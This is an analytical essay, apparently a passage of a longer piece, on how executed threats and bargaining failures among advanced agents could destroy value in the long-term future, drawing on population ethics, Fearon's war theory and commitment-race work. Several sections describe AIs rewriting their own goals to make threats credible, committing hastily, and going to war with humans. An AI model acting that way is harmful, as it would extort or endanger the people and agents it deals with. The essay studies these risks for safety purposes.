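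Surveys give similar numbers, though they are weak evidence. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) asked participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love and the rest as if they are being tortured. On average, participants said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than not. The break-even share of unhappy people is therefore about 24%, which corresponds to a k of about 3.

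An average like this can be misleading. If one person requires 99% happy people and another requires 50%, their average answer of 74.5% also implies a k of about 3, but their individual weights are 99 and 1, which average 50. Participants may also have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up study using a scale from −100 for the worst imaginable suffering to +100 for the best imaginable bliss, with −1 and +1 for very mild states. Participants still wanted 72% of people to be happy when both states were extreme, and 65% when both were mild.

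The follow-up also gives a reason to doubt that participants were weighing quantities at all. When the happy people were extremely happy and the unhappy people only mildly unhappy, participants still required 62% of the population to be happy. Someone adding up the scores would have accepted about 1%.

A small pilot study by Rozin and Royzman (2001), described by Caviola and colleagues, found much higher weights. Fourteen people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and none would accept fewer than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. However, many people who think a world is good overall would still refuse to hurt someone to create it.

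*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) sets out an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for it. One of its two main premises is that no number of slightly bad lives would be worse than a large enough number of terrible ones. If the conclusion is right, k isn't finite for suffering that deep, and no amount of flourishing elsewhere would offset a threat that produced it.

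### How bad would the threats be?

The footnote's figures assume that executed threats are as bad as possible. If the average executed threat is only a tenth as bad as that, the effective weight for k = 100 falls to 10, and the future is worth 0.89 instead of −0.01.

There is some reason to expect threats to be near the worst case, because a threatener wants as much leverage as possible from the resources they commit. But they want what is worst by the target's values, which may not be worst by other values. For example, a threat to fill a galaxy with blasphemous monuments might terrify a religious group, but by a hedonist's values the galaxy would only be wasted, with a k of about zero. Threats of suffering are likely to be bad on many views. Althaus suggests that people may agree more about what is bad than about what is good, and that there are probably more kinds of future that almost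 everyone would consider terrible than wonderful.

The formula also treats k as constant, so doubling the threats doubles the harm. But the first unit of suffering could take more resources to produce than later ones, because it has to be designed first. Small threats would then do less damage per unit of resources than large ones. The kind of harm could also change with scale. A threatener with few resources might choose a small amount of very intense suffering, which would have a much higher k for someone like Anna than a larger amount of mild suffering.

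Threats to destroy or withhold good things need a different calculation. Forethought worries less about them because specific harms give more leverage. That reason holds if k is large, but less clearly if k is close to 1. In the earlier button example, Alice spends $500 to destroy $10,000, or $20 for every dollar spent. If weapons could destroy resources at the same ratio, the victim would lose 20v for each unit spent on destruction. When v is 1, this is more than the harm from a unit spent on suffering if k is below 20.

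Withholding can take even fewer resources, since refusing to do something may require none. Forethought notes that the law today offers far fewer remedies against threats to withhold large benefits than against threats of harm. If the law prevented only threats of harm, extorters might therefore threaten to withhold things instead. The potential loss is smaller, however, because destroying or withholding every good thing in the universe would reduce its value to zero, while creating suffering can reduce it far below zero.

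### The same future on different moral views

The calculations so far assume that value is linear in resources. On a bounded view, where value has a limit, the effect of threats depends on whether the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit (joint aggregation) or applies separate limits to total goods and total bads (separate aggregation).

Suppose 99% of resources go to the best possible flourishing lives and 1% to executed threats. Divide the resources into 100 units, each of which can produce one unit of good or k units of bad. On the bounded views below, one unit of good is enough to reach the ceiling. Each view's score is relative to the best feasible future on that view.

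| Moral view | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint, k = 1 | 99 − 1 = 98, far above the ceiling of 1 | 1 |
| Bounded, joint, k = 100 | 99 − 100 = −1 | −1 |
| Bounded, separate, equal limits, k = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Bounded above only, separate, k = 100 | 1 − 100 = −99 | −99 |
| Linear, k = 1 | (99 − 1)/100 | 0.98 |
| Linear, k = 100 | (99 − 100)/100 | −0.01 |

The physical events are the same in every row. Someone with the first view would see no loss, while someone with the fourth would give up ninety-nine perfect futures to prevent this one. The broad pattern follows Forethought's analysis of types of moral view, though that essay describes the outcomes in words rather than numbers.

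On the jointly aggregated bounded view, threats don't reduce value until the bads nearly cancel the goods, and then value falls sharply. In the example, the score is 1 when k is 98, 0 when k is 99, and −1 when k is 100. A smoother limit would make the decline more gradual. The k at which value starts to fall also depends on how many resources produce what counts as good on this view. If only 5% of the non-threat resources do, the goods come to 4.95 units. The score is then 0.95 at a k of 4 and −0.05 at a k of 5, which is within MacAskill's range.

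This view may imply larger losses if the universe already contains a lot of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if there are many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total value of the universe only slightly, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. A bounded view then ranks our options much as a linear view would. A 1% threat share with a k of 1 would again destroy about 2% of the value that humanity could add.

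Under separate aggregation, by contrast, goods beyond the ceiling can't make up for bads. Forethought expects that a civilisation with the resources of space would reach both limits if even a small but meaningful share went to threats. The total would then be zero at best if the limits are equal, and negative if the limit on bads is further away or doesn't exist. In the example, with a k of 1, a threat share of 0.1% lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, whereas the loss on a linear view is only 0.002.

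Separate aggregation also makes harm irreversible for a reason unrelated to space. If bads can add up without limit, every atrocity permanently lowers the value of the best future still available, because later goods can't fully compensate for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this interesting but probably of little practical importance.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a lower limit on value is very implausible. In its thought experiment, a decision-maker faces a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. They can accept this future or gamble on a technology that will either painlessly prevent it or make it ten times as large. It seems reasonable to gamble only if the chance of the larger future is below one in ten, which suggests that making such a future ten times as large makes it ten times as bad. By contrast, making a wonderful society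 ten times as large doesn't seem to make it anywhere near ten times as good.

Suppose both intuitions are right, and a happy civilisation around one star is already close to the best possible future. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so a universe optimised for suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. A one in 10²² chance of this outcome would make the expected value of survival negative. With separate aggregation and a k of 1, a threat carried out in a single star system could cancel all the good in the universe.

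The article treats this as a problem for bounded views, which seems right. Many people have the intuition that a happy world of a hundred billion people is about as good as things need to get, but few would agree that one hellish star system among 10²² perfect ones makes the whole universe worthless. They may prefer joint aggregation, but then they must accept that enough happy lives elsewhere can make the hellish system irrelevant.

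On linear views, the score depends mostly on v and k. Forethought is uncertain about reaching a mostly great future on these views, even if bads get little weight, because groups with different linear values compete for the same galaxies. Suppose only a tenth of non-threat resources produce anything the view values, so v is 0.1. If k is 1, a 1% threat share lowers the future's value from 0.1 to 0.089, and competition accounts for far more of the shortfall than threats do.

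Groups might improve on this by creating something they all value, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If this raised v to 0.6, the future would be worth 0.584 after accounting for threats. But if k were 100, it would be worth about −0.41 even with this compromise.

### What moral uncertainty does to the total

For someone unsure which view is right, the obvious approach is to average the scores, weighted by how likely each view is. If all the views are linear and agree about the value of goods, only the average of k matters. A person who is 90% confident that k is 1 and gives a 10% chance that it is 100 has an average k of 10.9. A threat share of 1% then lowers the value of an otherwise perfect future by about 12 percentage points, six times the loss if k is 1.

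The average is therefore very sensitive to unlikely views. A 1% credence in a k of 10,000 adds 100 to the average, which is enough by itself to make the expected value negative at a threat share of 1%. If someone gives any credence to an infinite k, however small, the average is infinite.

Averaging across views also requires a common unit, and there is no agreed way to choose one. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several methods and notes that philosophers dispute whether comparing value across views is meaningful. One method gives every view the same distance between the best possible outcome and zero, another the same distance between the worst outcome and zero, and a third the same distance between the worst and the best.

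The choice has a large effect on the estimated loss. The example below gives equal credence to two linear views, one with a k of 1 and the other with a k of 100, and uses the future from the table above, in which 1% of resources go to threats. The loss is a share of the best feasible future's average value.

| What all views have in common | Share of value lost |
|---|---|
| Distance from zero to the best outcome | 51.5% |
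| Distance from the worst to the best outcome | 3.9% |
| Distance from zero to the worst outcome | 3.0% |

The first method gives much more influence to the view that weights bads heavily, because that view's worst outcome counts a hundred times as much as its best. The other two methods scale that view down until its worst outcome is comparable to that of the other views, so its goods count for almost nothing.

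Forethought's scale sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, so averaging its scores across views without adjusting them matches the first method. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the same issue for views with and without an upper limit. It is unclear whether a linear view's vast best future should count for more than a bounded view's modest one. If it should, the total depends mainly on how much value threats destroy on linear views, and the bounded views on which threats destroy no value change it little.

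## Why would advanced agents carry out threats that hurt both sides?

These calculations take the threat share as given, but it isn't obvious why it should be above zero. In the button example, pressing the button comes too late to change Bob's decision and only costs Alice money. If Bob knows that she will back down whenever backing down is better for her, he can ignore her threat and she has no reason to make it. One might expect highly intelligent agents to work this out and never carry out a threat.

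War presents the same puzzle. It harms both sides, so why don't they agree on the likely result in advance instead of fighting?

### Why a better deal exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that under broad conditions two rational states always have some settlement that both prefer to war. In his example, two people can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each person more than $30 is therefore better for both.

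More generally, suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would do harm worth a to A and b to B. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, the total harm from the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

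The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Two states that disagree about who should sit on a throne may have nothing to divide. Fearon still finds indivisible stakes a weak explanation for war, because states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. Clifton points out that a lottery only works if something binds the loser to accept the result. Galaxies are easy to divide, but a demand that nobody anywhere create a certain kind of being is harder to split, though one side could still drop it in exchange for something else.

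Fearon puts more weight on two other explanations. Each side may know things the other doesn't and have reason to lie about them, or they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal. Powell writes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that later research on war has emphasised the same two problems.

### Gambling on a weak opponent

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.5, at a cost to itself of 0.1. The war would cost B either 0.05 or 0.25, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A tough B, with the lower cost, expects 0.45 from fighting and will let A have up to 0.55. A weak B expects only 0.25 and will let A have up to 0.75. A makes a single demand, and war follows if B refuses.

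| A's demand | Tough B | Weak B | A's average result | Chance of war | Average share of prize destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.55 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | Fights, leaving A with 0.4 | Accepts | 0.575 | 50% | 7.5% |

A does better on average by demanding 0.75, even though half the time this leads to a war that destroys 15% of the prize. Neither side has miscalculated. A knows the odds and takes the risk because a weak B would concede so much more.

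Once B refuses, A can infer that B is tough, and both would now rather agree to a deal that gives A, say, half than fight. But if B expected A to lower its demand after a refusal, a weak B would refuse too, and A would never get 0.75. A therefore has a reason to commit in advance to fighting. Alice may likewise earn more on average, across all the people who might pay, if she is the kind of person who presses the button.

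B can't prevent the war by announcing that it is tough, because a weak B would make the same announcement. Fearon finds this problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was true, but the German government had good reason to expect such a warning whether or not Russia meant it.

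To convince others of its strength, a state has to do something a weak state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilise its army, which can itself make war more likely. Sometimes a state shows its strength by fighting, and Fearon suggests that a small nation may fight a losing war to show others that it is hard to subdue. An extorter who expects to make many threats has a similar reason to carry out a threat even when doing so loses money, because future victims will then take the extorter more seriously.

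Secrets about strength can be even harder to share. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have ruined it.

Whether the most destructive threats are also the least likely to lead to conflict depends on who would bear the costs. In the example above, A stops gambling if its own cost of war rises above 0.15, but raising B's costs can make war more likely. If war cost a weak B only 0.15, A would make the safe demand and avoid war. At 0.25, the possible payoff is large enough for A to take the risk, and it fights the tough B half the time.

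Now suppose B's cost could be anything between 0 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. A's best demand is 0.6, war breaks out a third of the time, and the average loss is 5% of the prize. If every cost triples, A demands 0.8, war is as likely as before, and the average loss triples to 15%. The loss peaks at 25%, when costs are five times their original level and A demands the entire prize. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) studies a different bargaining game and also finds that the probability of conflict doesn't simply fall as conflict becomes more costly.

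In these examples A makes one demand and B can only accept or refuse. Better bargaining procedures would help, but only up to a limit. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite derived that limit for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. In the standard case, each valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With full information the two would trade whenever the buyer valued the object more, for an average gain of 1/6. No voluntary procedure can achieve this without an outside subsidy. The best one leads to a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 above the seller's, and its average gain is 9/64, or 84% of the gain with full information.

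About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail under this procedure, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so only 16% of the value is lost. This is a useful indication of how much groups might lose by failing to reach a compromise, but a poor estimate of the damage from threats, because a buyer and seller who can't agree keep what they already had, while Bob is left with nothing.

### Promises about the future

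War can also break out when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B share a yearly income, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The full stream of income is then worth ten times the first year's. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. B has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year on.

Suppose war costs B one year's income. Fighting now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to B. To keep the peace, A can offer B all of this year's income, but from next year A will be strong enough to demand 80% of the rest, and B will do better to accept than to fight. Peace is therefore worth only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to B, so it attacks. B would still attack if war cost it up to 6, which is 60% of everything the two are fighting over.

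A can't credibly promise B a larger share in later years. As Fearon emphasises, B fears the terms it will have to accept after A has grown stronger, not necessarily an attack by A.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects this problem to be especially severe between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. AIs could grow stronger quickly with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they might also improve themselves. Any bargain based on the current balance of power could soon be out of date. Power could also shift this way between groups of humans if one gets access to AI progress faster than another.

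An advantage to striking first creates a related problem. In the earlier example, suppose A wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first but 0.4 if a tough B strikes first. A will wait only if it gets at least half of the prize, but B will attack if A gets more than 45%. No division keeps both peaceful, although both would prefer an even split to war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this extreme. He thinks they more often narrow the range of possible deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

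### When both sides commit

Better ways to make commitments could help prevent wars if wars happen because states can't bind themselves, but a party can also use them to commit to a demand. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to back down, because the other side must then concede or get nothing. If both sides do this at once, both may be unable to concede.

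The economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modelled this in 2008. In a simple version, two bargainers can each try to bind themselves to demanding the whole prize, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. If only one attempt succeeds, that bargainer takes everything. If neither succeeds, they split the prize equally, and if both succeed, both get nothing.

Suppose A expects B to make an attempt. If A doesn't try, it gets half the prize only if B fails, so its average share is (1 − q)/2. If A also tries, its average share rises to (1 − q²)/2, a gain of q(1 − q)/2. A gains even more from trying if B doesn't try. Both therefore try as long as each gives up less than q(1 − q)/2 to make the attempt, and they end in deadlock with probability q².

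| Chance that each commitment succeeds | Chance of deadlock | Highest worthwhile cost of trying, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.5% |

If both bargainers try to commit and each has a 50% chance of success, each gets an average of 37.5% of the prize, when they could have had half each by not trying. If commitments are certain to succeed, a bargainer gains nothing by trying to commit against someone who already has. One side may then take everything, but Ellingsen and Miettinen found that a high probability of conflict is also possible.

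According to Miettinen and Perea (2015), the result requires bargainers to make commitments before they start to negotiate. These commitments must be irreversible, require little sacrifice to make, and be of a kind that might fail. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reviews other models in which bargainers can choose to back down and know what they would lose by doing so. In those models, commitment typically affects who gets what but doesn't destroy anything.

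In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, bargainers learn how much backing down would hurt them only after they have made their demands. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reworks a version in which backing down is either harmless or too damaging to consider, and each bargainer knows only which is true for itself. If the chance that it is too damaging is below one half, there is some risk of deadlock in every equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. For example, if that chance is 40%, in one equilibrium both demand 70% of the prize and 16% of negotiations end in deadlock. When the chance is above one half, equilibria with deadlock still exist, but there are typically peaceful ones too.

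Dutta then changes the assumptions so that the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides face the same cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to give in. Deadlock then disappears entirely, because a larger demand leaves the other side with less to gain by giving in and so makes it more stubborn. Dutta also criticises Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, in which a failed commitment forces a bargainer to back down even if the other side is backing down too. It is hard to think of a real commitment that works this way.

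In these models, deadlock means only losing the prize, but an executed threat can be much worse. Suppose a deadlock in the simple version also triggers punishments that harm each side by d times the value of the prize. If each commitment attempt succeeds with probability q, trying to commit against an opponent who is also trying is worthwhile only if d is less than (1 − q)/(2q). This limit is 4.5 times the value of the prize if commitments succeed 10% of the time, half its value if they succeed 50% of the time, and only about 6% of its value if they succeed 90% of the time. Terrible punishments therefore deter parties with reliable commitments more effectively than parties with unreliable ones.

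The total expected loss is also limited when both choose to try. Each could have had an average of (1 − q)/2 by staying uncommitted, so together they can't expect to lose more than a share q of the prize. This limit only covers losses by the bargainers' own values, and it only holds if they have judged each other correctly. If they threaten to create suffering, the limit doesn't include how bad it is for those who suffer.

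People in experiments often avoid deadlock by aiming for an obvious compromise. Chlaß and Miettinen let pairs commit to minimum shares before dividing €12. Most chose something close to an even split, and by the late rounds they wasted almost nothing. Agreement is harder when there is more than one obvious compromise. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets but could win different-sized prizes. They could split the tickets evenly or give more to the person with the smaller prize so that both had the same expected winnings. Between 8% and 33% of negotiations failed, and failure was more common when both players knew enough to apply either standard.

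Groups with different values may not agree on what counts as an even split, because half of the galaxies could provide nearly all the possible value by one group's standards and exactly half by another's. Goldstein raises a similar concern about limits on war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but AIs may have no cities or civilians to spare.

### Several extortionists at once

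Deadlock can also happen when only one party receives threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same victim and try to outbid one another with worse threats. If the victim can't meet all their demands, some extortionists may carry out their threats.

The button example shows how this could happen. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice will press if he refuses. If she is the only extortionist, he does better by paying her $1,000, and nobody destroys anything. Now suppose nine people with identical buttons each demand $1,000, and each has an independent 20% chance of pressing if Bob refuses. Each payment is a larger share of what he has left. After five payments he has $5,000, and a sixth would cost him 20% of that to remove a 20% risk, so he gains nothing by continuing. If he stops there, there is a 59%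 chance that at least one of the other four will press.

If all nine care only about money, they were right to make the threat. About 56% of them get paid, and Alice's threat is profitable with a one-in-three chance of payment, even if she is certain to press. The destruction happens because there are so many of them, since Bob would have paid if only one had threatened him.

Baumann nevertheless doubts that threat auctions would work very well. As the number of extortionists grows, paying becomes more expensive and a policy of refusing everyone becomes more attractive. The example leaves out this response. It also leaves out coordination among the extortionists, who could agree to send only one of them to Bob, or combine their demands into a single payment he can afford. Whether competition among extortionists increases the damage therefore depends partly on how well they cooperate.

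### AIs that can inspect each other

Advanced AIs might be able to remove many of these causes of conflict. Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni ask which ones would remain if AIs could reveal their private information and make binding commitments.

Two AIs could settle doubts about their strength by inspecting copies of each other, but full disclosure might be dangerous, for example if it revealed how a secret weapon works. An AI could instead disclose its secrets only if the other commits not to use them against it. The two could then replace the war with a lottery that gives each side the same odds of winning. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2022 that AIs with these abilities always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning one that wastes nothing both could have kept. In principle, the AIs can also solve problems caused by an inability to make promises by binding themselves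 to a treaty.

Incompatible commitments would remain a problem. An AI may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to, and proving its commitment afterwards doesn't help if another has already made a conflicting one. Each may also hurry to commit first, which makes it more likely to act before it learns of the others' commitments.

Problems that AIs could solve in principle might still cause conflict early on. AIs could become able to start a destructive war before they can design trustworthy successors. If making themselves transparent takes time, AIs that do so may fall behind less cautious rivals. Other problems could be permanent. For example, a vast civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could only learn it by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

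Clifton warns that partial progress could increase the losses. If commitments become more credible, more agents may decide that threats are worth making. In the simple model above, raising the chance that each commitment succeeds from 30% to 60% raises the chance of deadlock from 9% to 36%.

Better prediction might not help either. Imagine that Alice and Bob are AIs that can simulate each other perfectly. Alice might foresee that Bob will refuse, and so make no threat. But Bob might instead foresee that Alice has committed herself to carrying out her threat, and so give in. Baumann sees no obvious solution even in this case. If only one of them can predict the other, the better predictor may be at a disadvantage. If that is Bob, Alice can commit herself knowing that he will see it and respond, but she can't see any commitment he makes.

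An AI might also carry out a threat because it wants the other side to suffer. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be so spiteful or unforgiving that it would lose nothing by its own values if it fought. Milder versions of these preferences are a more realistic concern. They reduce the range of deals that an AI prefers to fighting, and so make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

### Can it be rational to follow through?

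Some people may still doubt that a perfectly rational agent could carry out a pointless threat. Philosophers have debated this using the example of nuclear deterrence. A leader wants as little harm as possible and faces an enemy who can see through a bluff, so the best way to prevent an attack is to sincerely intend to retaliate. But if the enemy attacks anyway, retaliation only adds more deaths.

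The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if forming the intention to retaliate was the leader's best choice, then retaliating is rational too, even though the leader hates the result. In 1994 he changed his mind, arguing that it is rational to form an intention only if you expect that acting on it will leave you better off than if you had never formed it. Promises can pass this test. If your promise to help me leads me to help you first, you may be better off even after keeping it. Threats fail the test, since someone who has to carry out a threat would have done better never to make it.

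MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that this leaves the leader unable to deter an attack precisely because the leader cares so much about preventing harm. The later theory also rules out some useful promises. Suppose that if you bind yourself to cooperate with someone, there is an 80% chance that they will cooperate first. The promise may be an excellent bet, but in the other 20% of cases you would have to keep your word to a cheat and end up worse off than if you had said nothing. Gauthier accepted that his theory forbids such promises.

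MacIntosh thinks neither of Gauthier's theories can make it rational to act against one's own aims. He proposes changing the aims instead. A leader who comes to value retaliation for its own sake can sincerely intend to retaliate, and would be acting rationally by retaliating. MacIntosh argues that forbidding people to change their values for strategic reasons leads to contradictions, though many philosophers would call such a change bad faith.

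This possibility is more worrying with AIs than with people, because an AI may be able to rewrite its goals directly. If Alice were an AI, she could make herself want to press the button whenever someone refuses her. She would then be one of Clifton's unforgiving agents, and carrying out the threat would be no loss by her new values, though it would still be a waste by her old ones.

Even if Gauthier's later view is correct, threats might not be rare. An AI that violates it might collect more payments than one that follows it. And if every AI followed it, none could deter an attack by threatening retaliation that would hurt the retaliator and achieve nothing.

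### The probabilities that are missing

These models show how intelligent agents could end up carrying out threats, but not how often they would. The 7.5% loss in the war example depends on the assumed 50% chance that B is weak. If that chance were 40%, A would make the safe demand and there would be no war.

Conflict can be difficult to predict even when we know the conditions for it are present. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States often have secrets and conflicting interests without fighting, and explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Such a theory can help us identify dangerous situations, but we need a record of many similar ones to estimate how often they lead to conflict.

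Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests what such a record would need to include. He expects extortion to work well only if the threatener could gain more than they risk, the victim would lose less by giving in than by having the threat carried out, and carrying it out would hurt the victim more than the threatener. Alice's button meets all three conditions. During the Cold War, by contrast, a demand for money backed by a nuclear threat would have made little sense, because the threatener had too much to lose. Nobody knows how these gains and losses would compare in a dispute over galaxies, or how often the parties' commitments would succeed. In the simple commitment model, the chance of deadlock is 1% if each party's commitment succeeds 10% of the time, and 81% if each succeeds 90% of the time.

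## Could advanced agents make executed threats rare?

Threats only make sense if they sometimes work. In the button example, Alice profits on average only if Bob has more than a one-in-three chance of giving in. If she can see that he will never give in, threatening him can only cost her money, so she leaves him alone. Bob then loses nothing by being stubborn, because he never has to act on it.

Governments already try to deter threats by committing in advance not to give in. The United States, for example, has a public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, announcing such a policy discourages a government from paying, because it would lose credibility if it did. People can't prove what they would do in a crisis, but advanced AIs might be able to show each other their code. If every AI could show that it refuses all threats, nobody would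 gain by making one. The threat share would then be close to zero except for mistakes, and potential victims wouldn't have to surrender resources either.

### Giving in some of the time

Refusing every unfair demand can also prevent deals between groups that honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose A and B are dividing some galaxies, and neither gets any without a deal. B thinks an even split is fair, but A demands 60%. If B always refuses such demands, both end up with nothing, even though they disagreed about only a tenth of the galaxies.

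The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has popularised a less drastic policy, which is to accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the demander would do better on average by making a fair offer. A would get 50% for certain by making a fair offer. If B accepts the 60% demand with probability p, A gets 0.6p on average, which is less than 0.5 when p is below 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. B therefore accepts slightly less than 83% of the time, and the deal fails about one time in six. For any demand d above 0.5, B accepts with a probability just under 0.5/d.

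This works whether A is greedy or sincerely believes that 60% is fair. A has no reason to exaggerate, B usually gets 40% instead of nothing, and small disagreements rarely ruin a deal. If A demands 51%, the deal fails only about 2% of the time.

These failure rates are less reassuring if failure means an executed threat. Suppose A has committed to harming B if B refuses, and the harm to B would be worth ten times the prize. The table gives the average loss as a share of the prize.

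| A's demand | Chance of failure | Average loss if both only lose the prize | Average loss if A also carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| 55% | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| 60% | 17% | 17% | 183% |
| 75% | 33% | 33% | 367% |

At a demand of 60%, the two would lose less by abandoning the galaxies at the outset.

The last column assumes that A loses nothing extra when B refuses. If A loses an extra c times the prize, B can accept with any probability below (0.5 + c)/(d + c), which is higher because A has more to lose from a refusal. For example, if each side loses an extra 4.5 times the prize when B refuses a demand for 60%, B can accept 98% of the time. Together they then lose about 20% of the prize on average, only slightly more than the 17% they lose when a refusal causes no extra loss.

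Partial refusal therefore works well against threats that hurt both sides equally, however terrible they are, but badly against threats that hurt the victim far more than the threatener. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* calls the ratio of the victim's harm to the threatener's the threat ratio, which is 20 for Alice's button. At that ratio, the average loss from a demand of 60% rises towards 2.1 times the prize as the threats get larger.

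Pure extortion is harder still, because the fair payment is nothing. Bob can pay Alice slightly less than a third of the time without making her threat profitable. If she threatens him anyway, he refuses about two times in three, and the average destruction is $7,000. If pressing the button cost her only $50, he would have to pay less than 5% of the time to keep the threat unprofitable. When a threat costs this little, partial refusal is almost the same as total refusal, and it protects Bob only if it deters Alice from making the threat.

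### Who commits first?

The argument for refusing assumes that Alice learns Bob's policy before she commits. But she could commit first and leave him to adapt, and as noted earlier, letting them read each other's code doesn't clearly favour either.

Alice may have committed to carrying out her threat when she thought that most people would pay. In that case, her threat was a reasonable bet, even if threatening Bob was a mistake because he was never going to pay, and she is now bound to carry it out.

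Daniel Kokotajlo calls the general difficulty a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might yield and yield to anyone who has credibly committed. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. Who commits first matters less than what each agent knows when it commits, because an agent that has already learned of a rival's commitment can no longer ignore it.

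The agents would do better as a group if they all thought longer before committing. But each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less, so even a very intelligent AI might make its most important commitments before thinking them through.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs modify themselves, after some thought, to punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above what the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

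The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard rules for dividing gains, and they can differ a lot. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its best outcome. Suppose A always has a use for another galaxy, while B can get everything it wants from half of them. The Nash solution divides the galaxies evenly, which gives A half of its best outcome and B all of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds of the galaxies, so each side gets two thirds of its best outcome.

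If A demands two thirds of the galaxies and B thinks it should have half, together they want a sixth more than there are. Under partial refusal, B accepts A's demand just under 75% of the time, so just over a quarter of such deals fail even though neither side is trying to exploit the other. The two might learn to agree if they met often. But a group that lowers its standards whenever others refuse its terms is easy to exploit, so a cautious group might keep its standards.

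Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not carry over to AIs, which could make devastating commitments simply by changing their own code and could prove them to others more easily. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputations. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it. Even so, he isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

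*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI can take as long as it likes to choose its commitment, because it can avoid simulating its rivals until it has chosen. Since its rivals also choose without knowing the others' commitments, the post says, each AI has good reason to make a moderate claim and to punish small overlaps between claims mildly.

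In the post's example, two sides each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so together they lose only 6% of the pie. But the losses grow quickly with larger claims. Under the same rule, two claims of 55% would destroy 30% of the pie, and two claims of two thirds would destroy all of it.

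The author gave this solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI might make an exception and give in to opponents that committed without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't encourage anyone who doesn't know about it. But if many AIs reason this way, committing without that knowledge becomes worthwhile again.

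Refusing threats also requires recognising them. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying isn't making a threat in the relevant sense, because it would rather have the house than an unpaid loan. An owner who ignores the warning on principle will lose the house. Alice could therefore try to look more like the bank, either by changing her goals so that she wants to press the button, or by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate. Bob can refuse, as a policy, anyone who adopted such goals to get paid, but then he needs to know why Alice has them.

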